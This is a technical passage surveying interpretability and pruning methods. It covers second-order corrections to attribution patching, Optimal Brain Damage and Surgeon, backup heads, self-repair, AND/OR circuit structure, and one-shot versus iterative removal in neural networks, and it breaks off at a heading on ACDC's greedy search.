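Attribution patching keeps only ∇L · δ, so ½ δᵀHδ is the largest part of its error when δ is small. H contains the second derivatives of L with respect to the entries of this activation. If the activation is a single number and the patch sets it to zero, the term becomes hz²/2, which is Optimal Brain Damage's saliency applied to an activation instead of a weight.

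A head's output is a list of numbers, so δᵀHδ also includes terms for pairs of numbers within that list. It can be computed with two backward passes, without building the whole table H. The first pass gives the gradient ∇L. Multiplying the gradient by δ and summing gives a single number, and a second backward pass through that calculation gives Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. Multiplying Hδ by δ and summing gives δᵀHδ. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this took nearly three times as long as attribution patching.

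A parabola fitted at the starting point can still be inaccurate farther away. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and computes a new slope and curvature at the start of each. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The table below gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects.

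| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. The patch changed the activations so much that the fitted parabola overshot. Shorter steps reduced the error to below its original level.

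A single curvature correction can also be too small. In the earlier example of the saturated unit tanh(3α), removal lowers the output by 0.995, but the slope at α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.03. Adding the curvature at α = 1 raises the estimate only to 0.12, because the curve is almost flat there. Dividing the removal into five equal steps, and recomputing the slope and curvature at each, raises it to 0.98.

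The improvement may come mostly from evaluating the model at points beyond the starting point. Zhang and Wang compared five curvature steps with ten plain gradients along the same path, which take the same number of backward passes. The difference was not statistically significant on seven of nine tasks, and the curvature method was slightly better on the other two. Neither method helped much on factual completion. In Pythia-410M, both had an error of about 64%, compared with 69% for attribution patching.

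### Local and downstream curvature

To support their conclusion that most of the error comes from later layers, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with that of each neuron's activation function f, which maps its input z to its output. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting with the local value, ½ f″(z)δ², gave errors above 750%.

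For attention heads the conclusion is sound. A head's output passes into the residual stream through a linear map, so any curvature must arise later. The case for neurons is weaker. By the chain rule,

d²L/dz² = (dL/df) × f″(z) + (d²L/df²) × f′(z)²

The term with f″(z) comes from the neuron's own activation function, and the term with d²L/df² comes from later layers. The local correction that Zhang and Wang tested leaves out the factor dL/df, which differs in size and sign between neurons, so the correction would fail even if all the curvature were local.

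Their other results suggest that the activation function causes much of attribution patching's error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, it fell from 35.4% to 6.2%. The true effect of the swap is the same in both places, but patching after the function avoids the error caused by the function's curvature.

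Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their main comparison but included their own implementation of it in a smaller one on 20 prompts. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the curvature correction reduced it to 1.0%. They describe AtP*'s two repairs differently from Kramár and colleagues, so the result may not represent the original method.

### Flagging doubtful estimates

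The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇L · δ|)

An R near 0 means curvature barely changes the estimate, and an R near 1 means curvature could double or cancel it. For the saturated unit above, R is about 3, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, even though one correction recovers little of the true effect.

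Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates in Pythia-410M, looking for those that were wrong by more than 50%. A cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of them, but it flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only 36% of the flagged ones were that far off. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they split the parts into quarters by the size of their true effects, the area was above 0.97 in each of the top three, so the score is most useful for the parts that might belong in a circuit.

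One such part is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11), the GPT-2 head that attribution patching wrongly ranked 27th on the indirect object task. Its true effect was 0.765, but the estimate was 0.174. One curvature correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th. Its R was 1.32, well above the cut-off. After correction, the top 20 heads matched the true top 20 exactly.

Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) follows the original circuit paper in listing it as a previous-token head. According to Wang and colleagues, previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it. Induction heads use that information to detect that the second "John" is a repeat, while duplicate-token heads detect the repeat directly. If L4H11 is a previous-token head, a circuit without it might still detect the repeated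 name by the direct route and give the right answer, but it would be missing part of the other route that the full model uses.

### Correction from a few exact measurements

Another way to correct attribution patching is to measure some of its errors directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) introduces a method called Guided-AP. It relies on the finding that the errors for many neurons tend to have the same sign on a given prompt.

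In the main experiments, Guided-AP patches 256 neurons per layer. It draws 64 of them evenly from eight groups, ordered by estimated effect, and takes the median error of this sample. It then patches the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates, and adds the median error to the estimate of every neuron it hasn't measured. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

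The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks.

Guided-AP was also much faster than computing curvature for each neuron separately. It took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds per layer, while correcting 256 neurons once with Hessian-vector products took about 19 seconds and was less accurate. Five-step corrections of the same neurons took about 170 seconds. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, so the five-step correction had no advantage over exact patching on this hardware.

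Adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order unless they are ranked by absolute value. Guided-AP and plain verification both found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

A second version learns a separate correction for each attention head from 50 earlier prompts and applies it to the head's average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models on factual completion, but increased it by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect object task. The likely cause of the increase is biased sampling. The method had measured each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts differed from the head's usual errors.

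### From one part to several

All these corrections aim to estimate the effect of changing one part in an otherwise intact model. Patching parts i and j together adds an interaction term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which Zhang and Wang acknowledge can change the result for a whole circuit. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the same kind of term with their diagonal approximation.

Better single-part scores often lead to better circuits. Zhang and Wang corrected the scores of individual edges and built circuits from them for six combinations of model and task from the MIB benchmark. In five, the multi-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on the circuit performance ratio and the circuit-model distance. For the indirect object task in GPT-2, the distance fell from 0.035 with EAP to 0.025 with the correction. In Gemma-2-2B, the distance on the same task rose from 0.045 to 0.054, although the correction makes individual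 head estimates more accurate on that task.

The interactions can also be much larger than the curvature of a single part. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compares the combined size of each head's interactions with the head's own curvature. On the indirect object task in Qwen3-8B, the median ratio rose from 5.8 for a set of 32 heads to 77.2 for all 1,152.

The quickest form of the curvature correction computes one Hessian-vector product for all the heads and divides the result among them. Head i's share is ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its interactions with every other head, as if all of them changed at once. But the second-order term for patching head i alone is only ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, and isolating it takes a separate product for each head.

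Some pruning methods include the interactions between parameters. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1992 successor to Optimal Brain Damage, uses the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian when it chooses what to delete. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) scores each parameter by its gradient term plus the sum of its second-order terms with all parameters. But that sum also counts interactions with parameters that will stay in the network, so it isn't the exact change in loss from deleting any particular subset.

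Zhang and Wang also note that their correction doesn't address completeness. A backup head that does nothing until another head fails has a true effect of zero in the intact model, so even a perfectly accurate single-part score for it would be zero. A circuit built from such scores would leave the backup head out.

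## Interactions between parts: redundancy, cancellation and compensation

The effects of removing parts one at a time add up to the effect of removing them together only if the parts don't interact. The sum is too low if two parts duplicate each other, and too high if they cancel or depend on each other.

### Two weights and a backup

Suppose an output unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.2. Each input has a mean square of 1, and the average product of the two inputs is c. Let the error be half the mean squared change in the unit's output. Changing the weights by δ₁ and δ₂ raises it from zero to

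½δ₁² + ½δ₂² + cδ₁δ₂

The Hessian therefore has 1 on the diagonal and c off the diagonal. Deleting the first weight (δ₁ = −1) raises the loss by 0.50, and deleting the second (δ₂ = −1.2) raises it by 0.72. Optimal Brain Damage leaves out c, so it predicts an increase of 1.22 for deleting both.

If c is 0.9, the inputs carry nearly the same signal, so the two contributions reinforce each other and deleting both weights gives a true error of 1.22 + 1.08 = 2.30. If c is −0.9, the inputs are nearly opposite, so the contributions mostly cancel and the true error is 1.22 − 1.08 = 0.14. Deleting only one weight removes this cancellation and gives an error of 0.50 or 0.72, which falls to 0.14 when the other is deleted too. The single-weight scores are the same whether c is 0.9 or −0.9, so we can't use them to tell which case applies.

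Redundancy can also hide parts completely. Let a and b be 1 when a part is present and 0 when it is removed, and let the model's output be

M = a + b − ab

M = a + b − ab is 1 if at least one part is present and 0 otherwise. The slope with respect to a is 1 − b, and the slope with respect to b is 1 − a, so both first-order scores are zero when both parts are present. The exact effect of ablating either part alone is also zero, because the other part keeps M at 1. Removing both lowers M from 1 to 0. In a Taylor expansion, this entire loss comes from the cross term, which is the mixed second derivative (−1) times the two changes (−1 each), or −1. A search that scored each part once and applied a cutoff would discard both.

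Measuring the cross terms would solve this example, but Zhang and Wang note that the number of Hessian-vector products would grow with the square of the number of parts. The edges in GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs. Measuring pairs may also not be enough, because if a third part could do the job alone, removing any two would change nothing and every pairwise cross term would be zero.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* builds a toy transformer that computes a sharper gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output matches M whenever x and y are 0 or 1, but it is flat around x = y = 1, so derivatives of every order are zero there and cannot detect either input. None of the three discovery methods in that paper found both inputs.

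### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, set out in 1992 to use the whole Hessian. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and adjusts all the others at the same time to limit the damage. Like Optimal Brain Damage, it assumes that the network is at a minimum of the error and ignores terms beyond the second order. A change δw in the weights then costs ½δwᵀHδw. Deleting weight q means changing it by −w_q, so the problem is to

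minimise ½δwᵀHδw subject to δw_q = −w_q

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into the equation Hδw = −λe_q, where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The best change is therefore proportional to column q of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, and the condition on weight q fixes its size:

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

Putting this back into the cost gives the saliency:

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

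The algorithm deletes the weight with the smallest L_q, updates the remaining weights, recomputes H⁻¹ and repeats. If every off-diagonal entry of H is zero, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq, and L_q equals the saliency used in Optimal Brain Damage.

In the two-weight example with c = 0.9, the saliency of the first weight is 0.095 instead of 0.50, because the update raises the second weight from 1.2 to 2.1 to make up for the loss. With c = −0.9, the saliency is also 0.095, but the update lowers the second weight to 0.3 because it now has less to cancel.

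Hassibi and Stork tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on XOR, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They trained a network with nine weights to zero error. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to delete first. After Optimal Brain Surgeon's deletion and update, the network still solved the task perfectly. After either of the other deletions, retraining could not bring the error back to zero. The simpler methods sometimes chose correctly from other random starting points, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

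They had not expected the diagonal approximation to be so poor. The Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they examined, and many off-diagonal entries were comparable in size to the diagonal ones. These were small networks, so the finding doesn't establish how strongly the parts of a language model interact. But it shows that a trained network can violate the diagonal assumption badly enough to make the first deletion wrong.

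On larger problems, the method removed many more weights than earlier training had. For the three MONK's logic puzzles, Hassibi and Stork cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4, with the same accuracy and no retraining. Storing the inverse Hessian is impractical for large networks because its size is the square of the number of weights. *WoodFisher* and *The LLM Surgeon* later used approximations to apply the same idea to much larger networks, and both still updated the surviving weights.

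### A good small network that is no longer the original

Like retraining, the update preserves the outputs by changing the computation. In the two-weight example, it changes the surviving weight from 1.2 to either 2.1 or 0.3.

Hassibi and Stork illustrate this with a diagram of a two-weight network. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight, and retraining makes the second large. Optimal Brain Surgeon instead deletes the second weight and enlarges the first. The two pruned networks may have similar final errors. Someone who treated each one as an explanation of the original network would reach opposite conclusions about which weight mattered, even though the original used both.

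Hassibi and Stork also suggest that pruning could make networks more intelligible, because people could recover the logical rules behind the MONK's data from the small networks that remained. Those rules generated the data, but the original network with 58 weights may have fitted it in another way. Mozer and Smolensky's trimmed network, for example, sorted trains by a rule that the untrimmed one had not used. Pruning and retraining also changed the behaviour of another of Hassibi and Stork's networks, which converts text to speech sounds, reducing its test error from 5,259 to 4,701.

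### Can the replacement value compensate?

Circuit discovery usually leaves the weights alone, but the remaining parts still respond to whatever replaces the removed ones.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing an activation deletes information about the current input, which is the effect an importance score should measure, but can also introduce false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head's output from another prompt may point the model to a name that isn't in the sentence, and later components may then fail in ways unrelated to the head's normal role.

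Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model and the full model

Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the same constant on every input, so the replacement carries no information about the input. No other input-independent replacement gives a lower average loss. For the median component on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation, and 17.7% of that from using activations on random other prompts. Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing.

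The constant can also compensate for a missing part, much as a retrained bias would. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), so it needs both x and y to switch on, and that x and y are both 1 on half the test prompts and both 0 on the other half. If y is set to zero, the neuron never switches on. If y is set to its mean of 0.5, the neuron reaches only half its normal strength. If y is set to the optimal constant, 1, the neuron outputs x, which matches the full model on every test prompt.

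Optimal ablation would then give y an importance of zero. It is true that y adds no information to what the neuron gets from x, but the full model's mechanism still uses both. On a prompt where x is 1 and y is 0, the full model outputs 0 and the circuit outputs 1.

For whole circuits, Li and Janson optimise the constants together with the choice of edges. With 1,000 edges on the indirect object task, their circuits had 32% lower loss than circuits built with activations from matched altered prompts, and 88% lower loss than circuits built with activations from random prompts. The compensation is weaker than Optimal Brain Surgeon's, since a constant can't compute which name to output. But the search can still select edges that work well only with the fitted constants.

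Li and Janson also compared their circuits with circuits that researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a 29% lower loss than the hand-found circuit on the indirect object task. Under the other kinds of ablation, even smaller circuits had an 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-found one. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, because a careful manual study should have found the important parts. However, they fitted constants for the hand-found circuit too, and those constants could have made up for parts it left out. The comparison therefore can't show whether the gap is smaller under optimal ablation because there is less spoofing or because there is more compensation.

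### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Language models contain redundancy like that in the backup example. Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2 small at once, expecting the model to lose its ability to do the indirect object task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the correct name. The researchers chose the eight with the largest direct influence on the output after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them behaved much like ordinary name movers. The other four were more varied, and one of these tended to copy the subject of the sentence.

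Models can develop backups without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation similar to GPT-2's in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues suggested it had taught the model to tolerate missing parts.

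McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers run on the altered input. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it also disrupts later layers and so might be expected to lower it by more.

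Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit in two ways. A later attention layer increased its contribution, which is the Hydra effect proper, and MLP layers that normally lowered the preferred answer's logit lowered it less because there was less to counteract.

These mechanisms affect completeness differently. An MLP layer that counteracts an attention layer is active in the ordinary model, so removing it alone changes the output and a single-part score can detect it. The attention layer is at risk of being missed, because removing it also removes the MLP layer's counteracting effect, which makes the total change small. With a dormant backup, both the main part and the backup can look unnecessary.

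Counteraction also explains part of the compensation for the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to the two negative name mover heads, which suppress names that earlier heads have promoted. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress. The backup heads compensate by a different mechanism, so a circuit that includes them but omits the negative heads would only partly explain why the model withstands the name movers' removal.

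### Repair without a repair mechanism

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for compensation on ordinary text after ablating single heads instead of whole layers. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

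One study found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely between tokens. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation. Sometimes the model overcompensated and performed better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. A head that strongly supports the correct token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Dividing by a smaller number then amplifies everything that remains, including other support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication. Because the ablation itself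 creates this compensation, there is no backup part for a circuit to include.

Some of the remaining repair comes from individual MLP neurons that stop opposing the ablated head. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, but the neuron differed between prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. A circuit that keeps only neurons with high average scores could easily leave out most of these neurons.

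Rushing and Nanda think circuit analysis can still work despite self-repair. A circuit search only has to identify which parts are important, and a few parts matter so much more than the rest that partial repair will often leave them at the top of the ranking. This argument depends on the repair being partial, and they acknowledge that it may be complete on narrow tasks, which are what circuit researchers usually study. The 5% drop on the indirect object task came from removing an entire class of heads that the circuit depends on.

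They also report that backup name movers copy names on more general text even when nothing has been removed. They tentatively suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it signals to the others that it is done. If so, "backup" describes a head's role on one set of prompts, and a circuit that is complete for those prompts may assign the head the wrong role elsewhere.

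### Cancellation in the intact model

Some models cancel part of their own signals in ordinary use, without an unnatural intervention such as ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions are vectors of equal length, the later layer undoes about a fifth of the earlier one.

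To test whether the next layer was responding to the earlier one, the researchers strengthened or weakened the earlier layer's contribution. The next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer in some cases wrote in the same direction instead, partly replacing what was missing. The reversal was also selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer almost completely cancelled some directions in the earlier layer's output and reinforced others.

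A complete circuit for such a model has to include both the part that writes a signal and the part that removes it. Without the second, the signal stays in the residual stream and can reach later components that would never have received it in the full model. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the family most of the standard circuits come from, so tests on GPT-2 may understate the problem in newer models. But their study measured the directions of the layers' outputs, not the effect on any task, and a reversal in the residual stream doesn't always change the answer.

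### AND, OR and additive structure

Redundancy is easier to detect if the search uses denoising as well as noising, the usual form of patching. Denoising works in the opposite direction, starting from the altered prompt and restoring the original activations. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that each method misses a different kind of structure. The table gives the change in output for three ways of combining two parts, a and b. Both parts equal 1 before removal and 0 before restoration.

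| Structure | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: a + b | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| AND: ab | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR: a + b − ab | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but can miss those of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods find additive inputs. The table also suggests why averaging gradients between the two prompts can help. For the OR gate, each part's slope rises steadily from 0 at the original prompt to 1 at the altered one. The average slope is 0.5, so the two parts' scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

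Chen and colleagues also show that a circuit can pass common tests without containing complete gates. It needs only one input from each OR gate to reach the best possible output faithfulness, as with the identical sub-circuits A and B. Removing the circuit from the model exposes the missing OR input, but a circuit that contains only half of every AND gate can pass this test, because losing one input disables an AND gate.

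They combined the two directions and applied the result to GPT-2 small on three tasks, using ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning, which learns whether to keep or remove each edge. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing standard circuits with the same number of edges, so the combined circuits contained more of what the model could rely on. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, output faithfulness was nearly the same either way, so a researcher using only that score would have had no reason to prefer the more complete circuit.

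The combined method also made the circuits more consistent across random seeds. Edge Pruning's 1,000-edge circuits for the indirect object task differed from each other by about 90 fewer edges under the combined method than under the standard one. Chen and colleagues attribute the standard method's extra variation to an arbitrary choice between interchangeable OR inputs. But their combined Edge Pruning circuits come from averaging two separately learned masks, which would probably make the results more stable even without OR gates.

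The labels for individual edges are less certain. An edge counts as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. When Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component, the effects broadly matched these labels. The OR edges also tended to come from heads with the same function, and the AND edges from heads with different functions. However, they compared noising and denoising circuits of about equal size, which makes the numbers of AND and OR edges about equal whatever the model contains. We therefore can't infer much from these counts about how common each structure is.

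Denoising may also miss a dormant backup. In the OR gate, both parts are active on the original prompt, so restoring either one is enough to recover the output. But if a backup head contributes little on the original prompt, restoring it recovers little of the output. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only because they removed the main heads and then searched the damaged model again.

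## One-shot, iterative and learned-mask removal

Many circuit searches score every part once, in the intact model, and apply a cutoff, so they never take the second measurement that revealed the backup name movers. Other searches rescore after each removal, or use gradient descent to choose all the parts together. In pruning experiments, rescoring usually preserves a network's outputs better than scoring once when most of the network is removed. It is less clear whether rescoring keeps the parts the full network relied on.

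### The three procedures

One-shot removal uses only scores from the full network:

1. Score every part in the full network.
2. Keep the k parts with the highest scores and remove the rest.
3. Test what remains.

Iterative removal updates the scores as the network shrinks:

1. Score every remaining part in the current network.
2. Remove a small number of parts with the lowest scores.
3. Repeat until k parts remain, then test them.

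Learned-mask removal has no ranking:

1. Give every part a switch with a value between 0 and 1, and leave the weights fixed.
2. Run the network with these switches, and measure how far its output is from the full network's. Add a penalty for keeping too many parts.
3. Adjust all the switches by gradient descent, and repeat from step 2.
4. Round each switch to 0 or 1, then test the result.

These methods can treat the two interchangeable inputs of an OR gate differently. One-shot removal discards both, while iterative removal discards one and then keeps the other because it has become essential. A learned mask with a size penalty also tends to keep only one, and which one may depend on the mask's starting values.

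### Up to 140 rounds of scoring

In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) tested how much extra pruning rounds help. In up to 140 rounds, they removed 98.85% of the weights from a small network that reads handwritten digits and 95.6% from two larger networks that classify small photographs, VGG11 and an 18-layer residual network. They kept the surviving weights fixed until after the last round, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to circuits.

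They compared four scores: magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage, a linear score (the weight times the slope of the loss) and a quadratic score that adds the curvature term. Pruning over more rounds sharply reduced the change in training loss for every score except magnitude. Magnitude pruning did not improve because its ranking cannot change while the weights are fixed. The table gives the average change in loss after 140 rounds, where lower is better.

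| Network | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Residual network | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

These figures also depend on a penalty that discourages removing large weights, and each is for the penalty strength that worked best. On VGG11, results with the linear and quadratic scores differed by 0.04, while results varied by about 0.2 between random seeds, so curvature added little with enough rounds. Pruning this much did serious damage even with the best scores. In the residual network, it raised the error rate by 21 percentage points with the quadratic score and by 74 with magnitude.

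### What extra rounds correct

Laurent and colleagues attribute the benefit of pruning in rounds to locality, since a Taylor series is accurate only near its starting point. Let Δ be the vector of changes to the weights and ‖Δ‖ its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The error of the linear estimate grows roughly with ‖Δ‖², and that of the quadratic estimate with ‖Δ‖³. Deleting more than nine million weights at once makes ‖Δ‖ very large. Pruning in rounds divides the change into shorter steps, with the slopes recomputed before each one.

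Each deleted weight still goes to zero in a single step, no matter how many rounds there are. Extra rounds therefore do little to correct the estimate for a saturated unit such as tanh(3α), whose slope underestimates the effect of removing that unit alone. They mainly help by accounting for interactions between weights deleted in different rounds.

In the earlier two-weight example with c = 0.9, deleting the first weight raises the error by 0.50 and changes the slope for the second weight from 0 to −0.9. Deleting the second weight then adds 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 through the slope and 0.72 through the curvature. The total is 2.30, which equals the true error. Optimal Brain Damage ignores the slope, so it would still predict 0.72 for the second deletion after rescoring. Laurent and colleagues say it fell behind on two of the three networks because it ignores the slope, which is no longer zero once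 the first round of deletions moves the network away from the minimum that the method assumes.

Removing a fixed fraction of the remaining weights each round took about a tenth as many rounds as removing a fixed number to reach the same result. Later deletions involve more important and often larger weights, so it helps to remove fewer per round as pruning proceeds. Even with 140 rounds, a fixed-fraction schedule deletes about 200,000 of VGG11's weights in the first round.

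EAP-IG and the multi-step curvature correction also recompute gradients, but they do so at steps along the path between the original and altered activations. A circuit search may need both these steps and rescoring, because the steps address curvature along the path and rescoring addresses the effect of having removed other parts.

### Retraining hides the difference

Laurent and colleagues then retrained the pruned networks and checked whether a smaller change in loss led to better final accuracy. The rank correlation between the change in loss and the final rise in error was 0.67 for the digit network, but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. In the two larger networks, the quadratic score's advantage over magnitude in training loss disappeared after one pass through the training data.

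Something similar happens in language models. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3-8B and then fine-tuned it. Removing layers at random gave results competitive with removing those chosen by the better scoring methods.

This is a reason not to spend much effort on preserving the loss when pruning for compression. Circuit searches don't retrain, so the loss immediately after removal matters more for them, and extra rounds clearly improve it.

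### Layer collapse and importance after pruning

Pruning by one-shot scores can also remove an entire layer, which disconnects the network's input from its output. Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues named this failure layer collapse in 2020, when they introduced the pruning method SynFlow. It can happen because the average gradient score is lower in larger layers. In a simple network of ReLU layers without biases, doubling every weight in one layer doubles the output, so the sum of weight times gradient is the same for every layer. If that sum is 100, the average score is 1 in a layer of 100 weights but 0.01 in a layer of 10,000. A single cutoff for the whole network could then delete the larger layer completely.

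Rescoring the remaining weights between rounds makes pruning less likely to remove a whole layer. As a layer shrinks, its total score stays the same, so the average score of its remaining weights rises. SynFlow uses many rounds for this reason. A transformer is harder to disconnect because the residual stream carries information past any layer that a search removes. A shared cutoff could still remove too much from layers whose scores are on a smaller scale, as Molchanov and colleagues found in image classifiers.

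SNIP, a one-shot method, scores each weight by the magnitude of the weight times its gradient in the full network. *Progressive Skeletonization* (2020) introduced a later method, FORCE, which aims to estimate each weight's importance in the small network that will remain after pruning (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022, *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*). Because that network isn't known in advance, FORCE approaches it by scoring and pruning in rounds, without retraining. This is a sensible aim for compression, where only the small network will be used. When the method is used to find a circuit, however, its scores estimate how much a weight matters within the circuit rather than in the full model.

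### Pruning scores on image circuits

Hamblin and colleagues compared these methods directly on circuits that each had to reproduce the activations of one filter in an image network. They removed kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one feature map to another, without retraining. They tested 60 filters in each of five networks and used 2,000 images to compute the scores.

SNIP, FORCE and the activation-times-slope score of Molchanov and colleagues all did better than magnitude. The three performed about equally well, with the activation-times-slope score slightly ahead in some cases. Rescoring therefore gave FORCE no clear advantage over one-shot methods, unlike in Laurent and colleagues' experiments.

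The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Hamblin and colleagues used the absolute correlation between the filter's original activations and those in the circuit. A circuit that halves every activation or reverses every sign still gets a perfect score of 1. Rescoring could have brought the activations closer to their original strength without improving the correlation.

### When one-shot removal wins

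*One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared one-shot and iterative pruning with the same score and final size. In convolutional image networks, one-shot pruning usually did better when less than about 80% of the weights were removed, and iterative pruning did better beyond that. Iterative pruning also did better in transformers. In a small language model trained on children's stories, removing only 10–20% of the weights in one shot reduced performance.

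In the experiments comparing one-shot and iterative pruning, the network was retrained after every cut, so one-shot pruning may have succeeded at lower pruning levels because it had one long period of retraining instead of many short ones. Circuit searches often remove more than 95% of a transformer's edges and do not retrain, and both facts make them more like the cases where iterative pruning did better.

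Hinostroza and colleagues compared one-shot and iterative removal without retraining the model. They scored each layer of Mistral-7B by how much accuracy on a mathematics dataset fell when they removed it, and cut 8 of the 32 layers. Accuracy was 0.22 after one-shot removal and 0.44 after iterative removal. They measured every effect directly, so errors in a Taylor estimate cannot explain the gap.

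The scores changed because the layers interact. Layer 17 was moderately important at first and became highly important after later layers were removed. Several layers initially looked harmful because removing any one of them improved accuracy, but they became neutral or useful once layer 23 was removed. A circuit search that discarded every part with a negative effect at the start would have removed all of these layers.

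In Llama-3-8B, iterative removal did better than one-shot removal on five of eight tasks, by as much as 84.0% to 52.2% on a set of yes/no questions. One-shot removal was ahead on the other three, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that differences between the training and test questions may explain those three results. They also point out that their procedure is greedy. It takes the best single step each time and never goes back, so it can miss a better combination of layers.

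### ACDC's greedy search

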